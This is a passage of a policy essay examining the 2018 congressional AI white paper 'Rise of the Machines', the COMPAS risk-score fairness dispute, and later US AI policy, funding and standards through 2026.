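Chatbots are an even harder case. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

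Existing law covers part of this, since a company may not mislead customers about the safety of any product. It is much less clear whether that protection is adequate. A lawsuit usually comes after the harm. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, had made a similar complaint in April about the Federal Trade Commission, which he said was comfortable "after something goes bad". A court can decide whether OpenAI misled people, but it is poorly placed to work out how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager.

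Chatbots also have no obvious equivalent of the FDA, because the same chatbot may be a tutor, a companion and a source of medical advice. Hurd and Kelly's procedure assigns each use to whoever already regulates it, but does not specify who should test the whole product before release.

Hurd and Kelly's condition about standards makes this worse. They set no deadline for agreeing on standards and did not say who would decide when agreement was wide enough, so a company that disliked a proposed rule could delay it by continuing to argue about how to measure safety.

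Defenders can reply that regulators cannot enforce a required level of safety without a way to measure it, and that existing law applies in the meantime. This is a good answer for some rules, such as a maximum error rate for medical software. But a regulator doesn't need to measure safety to enforce other rules, such as Etzioni's proposal that AI systems disclose that they are AI.

Waiting also gives up useful pressure on industry. Shapiro, who was not keen on regulation, told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that concern about government action sometimes drives industry to act. Buchanan warned that people might agree on weak practices and think their work was done. Hurd and Kelly could have met most of these objections by asking NIST for a standard by a fixed date and letting agencies act without it if NIST missed the deadline.

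### Accountable and inspectable

Hurd and Kelly wanted public agencies to make the algorithms they use "accountable and inspectable" without waiting for a standard.

Isbell, who supplied the word "inspectable", had argued for disclosing training data and explaining decisions. He told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that it is useful to know if a medical AI learned to detect heart attacks mostly in men. He also argued that a bank or court should be able to say why it rated someone as high risk, because a rating alone is less useful and easier to abuse.

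Isbell had encountered the data problem himself. When he worked at MIT, a friend complained that Isbell was breaking the lab's face-recognition software. The software failed on Isbell because its pictures were of people with much lighter skin. Someone who had inspected the pictures could have predicted the failure.

Etzioni objected by asking which of two diagnostic systems you would want for your child, a transparent one that is 80 percent accurate or a less transparent one that is 99 percent accurate. Most parents would choose the second. Buchanan agreed in April that an explanation might matter less in diagnosing cancer, but he still thought explanations were vital where bias was a concern.

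The dilemma is less troubling for the decisions Hurd and Kelly mainly had in mind. The dilemma assumes that someone has already measured both systems' accuracy, which is itself a form of inspection. Accuracy is difficult to measure in criminal justice, because a court that keeps someone in jail never learns whether that person would have offended if released. A defendant also needs to know the reasons for a decision to challenge it, while a patient mainly wants the right diagnosis.

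The gain in accuracy may not exist either. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time, and a formula using only age and number of past convictions did about as well. For this task, a court could have used a transparent method without losing accuracy.

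COMPAS was also the subject of the ProPublica investigation that Hurd and Kelly used as their main evidence of bias. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower risk.

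Hurd and Kelly misstated this result. They wrote that black people were almost twice as likely to get a higher-risk label "despite the fact" that those with the label did not go on to commit another crime, but most people with the label did reoffend. Kelly had described the finding correctly in February.

They also left out the rebuttal from Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, that its scores were equally calibrated, meaning that the same score implied about the same chance of reoffending for either race. ProPublica's own data largely supported this. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

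Both sides could be right because the two groups had different overall rates of reoffending. An invented example shows how:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 300 | 300 |
| People who reoffend | 150 | 120 |
| High-risk labels | 200, of whom 120 reoffend (60%) | 100, of whom 60 reoffend (60%) |
| Low-risk labels | 100, of whom 30 reoffend (30%) | 200, of whom 60 reoffend (30%) |
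| High-risk labels among people who do not reoffend | 80 of 150 (53%) | 40 of 180 (22%) |

A label means the same thing in both groups, but harmless people in Group A are more than twice as likely to get the bad label. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that no score can be calibrated and also balance both kinds of error between groups with different base rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

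Northpointe's reply does not settle the matter, because the records show new arrests and charges, which are an imperfect measure of crime. If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, a score can predict arrests equally well for both races and still be unfair. Etzioni pointed out that human judges are often biased themselves, so a flawed tool might still be an improvement.

Inspecting the algorithm would not resolve this dispute, because someone would still have to choose which kind of error matters more. Buchanan had told the Subcommittee that much of the work of detecting bias is first defining it. ProPublica found the disparity by matching scores with later records, without seeing how COMPAS calculated the scores. Hurd and Kelly never defined "accountable", but a useful minimum would be for agencies to publish their error rates for each group and say which definition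 of fairness they had chosen.

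## What followed in US policy, and how much of it came from the report

Much of what Hurd and Kelly recommended later happened in some form, but many other people wanted the same things. The best evidence of their influence is a later document that cites the white paper. It is also good evidence if Hurd or Kelly carried an idea forward themselves, for example by putting it in a resolution. The evidence is much weaker if the only sign of a connection is that the government did something they had recommended.

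Two federal actions on 26 September 2018, the day after the report's release, resembled its recommendations but had begun too early to be responses to it. The National Science Foundation asked for public comments on updating the Obama administration's plan for AI research, and four senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence in Government Act, which would have had the government's personnel office identify the AI skills that federal staff needed. Hurd and Kelly had just urged the administration to build on the Obama reports and train federal staff in AI. The law firm alert Akin Gump's *Policymakers Focusing in on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) covered both actions alongside the white paper. But a bill takes more than a day to draft, and Inside Global Tech's *AI Updates* (2018) reported that the White House had set up the committee overseeing the research plan's update in May.

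### The reception in 2018

Most of the coverage summarised the white paper without arguing with it, but the summaries could leave readers with very different ideas of what it recommended. Axios (2018) listed four recommendations: more research money, open data, standards and Grand Challenges. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, listed four others, on the workforce, privacy, bias and malicious use, and omitted what Hurd and Kelly called their chief recommendation. The lists could differ this much because Hurd and Kelly scattered their advice across the paper.

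Several reporters focused mainly on China. Weddell (2018), in *Sounding an AI alarm in Congress over China*, quoted Hurd as saying that "whoever masters AI will have an outsize role in this world". The Next Web misreported a forecast about all research and development as one about AI in its headline, *China will outspend US on AI research by end of 2018* (2018). Hurd and Kelly's mislabelled chart had made this error easy.

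The criticism was mild. HPCwire, a supercomputing trade publication, said the paper was probably not alarmist but was "full of worry". Akin Gump said the paper made no recommendations on malicious use, which is a little harsh but close to the truth.

Hurd himself pointed to a more important gap when he told reporters on a call that people still needed to ask whether and how the public would see the information that makes an algorithm inspectable (Federal Times, *Members of Congress look to make AI a priority*, 2018). If only the agency can inspect its algorithm, a defendant with a high risk score is not much better off.

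On the same call Hurd said the country needed "a national strategy" for AI, like those for quantum computing and nanotechnology. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, also told Axios, "There is no national strategy." Hurd and Kelly had not asked for one in those terms in the white paper, but they spent much of the next two years trying to write one.

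### From the white paper to a House resolution

In October 2019 Hurd and Kelly began working with the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC), a centrist think tank in Washington. Kelly said the country was "woefully underprepared for this technological revolution", according to ASME's *Reps. Kelly & Hurd Partner with Bipartisan Policy Center*. The BPC brought together people from business, universities, civil society and government. In 2020 it published four papers, on the workforce, national security, research and ethics.

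These papers were much more specific than "Rise of the Machines". According to National Journal's *As Congress pushes 'piecemeal' AI bills, two lawmakers press for cohesive strategy* (2020), the workforce paper had 25 recommendations, most of them addressed to particular committees and agencies. In 2018 Hurd and Kelly had only advised agencies to talk to employers and unions about retraining. Now they wanted to let students use Pell Grants, the main federal grants for poorer students, for AI job training, and to create training accounts that workers and employers would both pay into.

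At least two of the four papers cite the white paper: the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Cementing American Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, written with CNAS, and the national security paper, written with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In both, the researchers said they wanted to "further advance" Hurd and Kelly's 2018 work. These researchers were working with Hurd and Kelly at the time, so their citations are weaker evidence that the white paper changed anyone's mind than citations from people with no connection to them would be.

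On 16 September 2020 Hurd and Kelly introduced the results as a concurrent resolution, H.Con.Res. 116. Both chambers have to agree to a concurrent resolution, but it does not go to the president or become law. It contained 78 actions, according to FedScoop's *Hurd, Kelly make final push to create a national AI strategy*. The text again names the white paper and quotes its warning about political leadership. The copy on the website of one cosponsor, the Massachusetts Democrat Seth Moulton, is the September 2020 text, although the upload seems to date from 2023 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Concurrent Resolution*, 2020).

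Hurd was about to retire, so he had little time. He said that he and Kelly were "twisting arms" for more cosponsors, and that the recommendations could also become separate, narrow bills, which are easier to pass (FedScoop, *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session*, 2020). The House never voted on the September resolution (BillSponsor, *House Concurrent Resolution 116*).

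Instead, Hurd introduced a revised version, H.Res. 1250, on 4 December that needed only the House's agreement. Kelly was among its eight cosponsors, four from each party. The Speaker referred it to six committees. Four days later the House took it back from all six and agreed to it without objection, according to ProPublica's *H.RES.1250* (2020). This shows that no member opposed it enough to block it, though a nonbinding resolution is easier to pass this way.

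Kelly told the House that day that the resolution was "born out of those hearings" and was the culmination of over a year's work with the BPC. The resolution is the best-documented example of the white paper's influence. Hurd and Kelly continued their own work for two years, and the House adopted the resolution that came out of it.

### What the House kept, dropped and added

Finding 14 of the House's *H. Res. 1250* (2020) names "Rise of the Machines", its two authors and the hearings. It repeats their conclusion that the United States cannot keep its lead in AI "absent political leadership from Congress and the Executive Branch".

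The House also kept Hurd and Kelly's rule of looking at existing law first. In Section 6, it made a review of existing regulatory frameworks "the starting point" for federal oversight of AI, then asked congressional committees to work out which laws apply to AI, whether there are gaps, and how to fill them. "Rise of the Machines" had set out nearly the same steps but left them to the federal government in general.

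In H.Res. 1250, the House left out the weakest part of the 2018 rule, the condition that a widely agreed safety standard should come before any new regulation. The resolution calls standards and measurement essential but doesn't require regulators to wait for them. It adds that regulation should account for the risk of each application.

The December text does not keep "accountable and inspectable" as a requirement. The closest replacement is a request for agencies to develop policies for identifying the data used to train their algorithms and the data those algorithms analyse. This request was missing from the September version and matches half of what Isbell had asked for in 2018, since he also wanted algorithms to explain their decisions. The House weakened the September text on privacy. Hurd and Kelly had wanted committees to "enact Federal privacy legislation", a call that the Electronic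 Privacy Information Center highlighted in *Reps. Hurd, Kelly Introduce Resolution to Guide U.S. AI Policy* (2020). The December text changed this to "advance Federal privacy reforms".

The biggest additions in H.Res. 1250 concern national security. The resolution calls export and investment controls important tools for keeping sensitive AI technology, including chips and the machines that make them, from China and Russia. The white paper had treated China mainly as a reason to spend more at home. Export controls later became a central part of US policy, but the white paper had not recommended them, so they are poor evidence of its influence.

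The House also wanted the United States to talk to China and Russia about "shared concerns about artificial intelligence safety" and to set up crisis communications, so that an accident involving AI would be less likely to escalate. CSET and the BPC had warned that military competition could push countries to deploy systems they had not tested and did not understand. "Rise of the Machines" did not cover AI that fails without anyone misusing it. Hurd and Kelly's 2020 resolution recognised the problem, though mainly in weapons and intelligence.

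### Research money

Hurd and Kelly had asked for a "steady increase" in research spending without giving a figure. The BPC's research paper set a target of $25 billion a year for AI by fiscal year 2025. CNAS had already proposed the same target in December 2019 (Work 2019), so the figure came from CNAS and not from the Subcommittee's hearings.

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) put unclassified defence spending on AI research for fiscal 2020 at about $4 billion and the White House's request for non-defence AI research at nearly $1 billion. The target therefore meant a fivefold increase in AI research spending in five years, or about 38 percent a year. The BPC called this "realistic and doable". H.Res. 1250 has no figure, only a statement that the government "should increase investments".

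By fiscal 2025, the federal government was spending roughly $3.3 billion a year on AI research outside defence, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. That is more than three times the 2020 request, if agencies counted AI research in the same way. But the $25 billion target included defence, and meeting it would have required almost $22 billion from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, over five times the unclassified 2020 figure. The government almost certainly fell far short. It also missed the target set in 2021 by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a government advisory body, which called for $16 billion outside defence by 2025, about five times what was actually spent.

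The growth in federal AI funding matches what the white paper recommended but did not necessarily come from it. The White House and the commission were already proposing to double non-defence AI research spending in 2020, so more funding had plenty of support without the white paper. CSIS noted that in 2024 a House task force on AI credited American leadership largely to decades of federal investment in research. Hurd and Kelly had made the same argument, but so had most of the people who testified to them.

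Hurd and Kelly's recommendation covered all federal research spending, not just AI, and they named seven agencies that needed more. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* compares whole research budgets for three of them. In fiscal 2026, research funding rose by 1 percent at the National Institutes of Health, but fell by 2 percent at NASA and 3 percent at the National Science Foundation. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so even the 1 percent increase was probably a cut in real terms.

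President Trump's fiscal 2026 budget request would have cut the National Science Foundation's budget by $4.9 billion, to $3.9 billion, while keeping its spending on AI and quantum technology level, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Congress rejected most of the cut. In April 2026 the White House requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, according to Buntz's *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (2026).

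Hurd and Kelly did not recommend protecting AI while cutting related science. The Bipartisan Policy Center had warned that money for AI should not come at the expense of other disciplines, partly because advances in fields such as neuroscience can improve AI. Training a researcher also takes years, and a student who loses a grant may not return when budgets improve.

### Open data

The government followed the recommendation on open data most exactly. The OPEN Government Data Act became law in January 2019, less than four months after the white paper, as title II of a larger act on using evidence in policymaking (Public Law 115-435). But the House had already passed it in 2017, before the first AI hearing, as Hurd and Kelly acknowledged. The bill was popular and would probably have passed without their endorsement.

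"Rise of the Machines" had also asked the administration to carry out the law's open-data provisions "as quickly as possible", but implementation was slow. Almost two years after the law passed, the House used H.Res. 1250 to ask agencies again to implement title II, which contains those provisions. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the agencies, issued its main guidance on them only in January 2025. Implementing the law was harder than passing it because each agency had to find out what data it held and decide what it could safely publish.

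### Regulation and standards

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on maintaining American leadership in AI, in February 2019. It directed agencies to make computing power and government data more available for AI research, and it led NIST to publish a plan for federal work on AI standards that August, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. In January 2020 the Office of Management and Budget drafted guidance telling agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hold AI back. These measures resemble the white paper's proposals, but also what the technology industry had been asking for and what a Republican administration would have been inclined to do anyway.

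The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, set up an office to coordinate federal AI research and directed NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. H.Res. 1250 came too late to have prompted the act. The House adopted the resolution only weeks before the act became law, but members had introduced the act in March 2020, and by July the House's defence bill already contained several AI amendments, according to National Journal. The 2018 paper might have contributed, though there were so many AI commissions and proposals in Washington by then that it is hard to credit any one of them.

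NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST had become the "key player" in standards that Hurd and Kelly wanted. The framework is mostly a process for organisations to identify, measure and manage risks. It does not provide a common scale for comparing the safety of chatbots, so a strict reader could argue that the white paper's condition for new regulation remains unmet.

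For the most capable models, the White House has also relied on voluntary commitments from companies. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that they would, among other things, test new models before release, partly with outside experts. In December 2026 Congress was considering tighter controls on AI chip exports as part of its annual defence bill, which, unlike these commitments, would be legally binding.

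Hurd and Kelly would have recognized the reliance on voluntary steps. But the 2023 commitments applied to companies that build general-purpose models, which Hurd and Kelly's procedure did not cover.

### Oversight of the government's own AI

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued a policy close to the report's recommendation on consequential decisions. It told federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely effects and give people a way to appeal. These requirements are more useful than the report's similar phrase "accountable and inspectable", because an official can check whether an agency has met them. The policy does not cover the state and local bodies that the recommendation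 also included, though many of the risk scores that worried Hurd and Kelly were used in local courts.

Hurd hoped that Congress would enforce good practice by publishing grades. He had wanted AI on the committee's technology scorecard since the first hearing, and in September 2020 he still hoped for "some beautiful scorecard" for AI, though he admitted that he did not know what it would measure, FedScoop reported. The existing scorecard had changed how agencies managed their technology, he said, and in August 2020 all of them had received passing grades for the first time. But grading an agency's algorithms is much harder than checking how it buys computers, because it requires deciding which errors matter.

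### The authors and witnesses afterwards

Hurd joined OpenAI's board in 2021, a few months after leaving Congress, and left it in 2023 while running for president. Kelly stayed in the House. Clark left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Buchanan, who was teaching at Georgetown by the time the white paper came out, became an AI adviser in the Biden White House.

The later jobs of Hurd, Clark and Buchanan don't show that they carried the paper's ideas with them. OpenAI had reasons to want Hurd, a former congressman with a computer science degree and a background in the CIA, whether or not he had written about AI. The Subcommittee had invited Clark and Buchanan because they already knew the subject, and that knowledge helps explain their later jobs. Buchanan held some of his views before Hurd and Kelly quoted him, so if his views shaped policy in the Biden White House, the white paper may have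 drawn on his thinking more than it influenced it.
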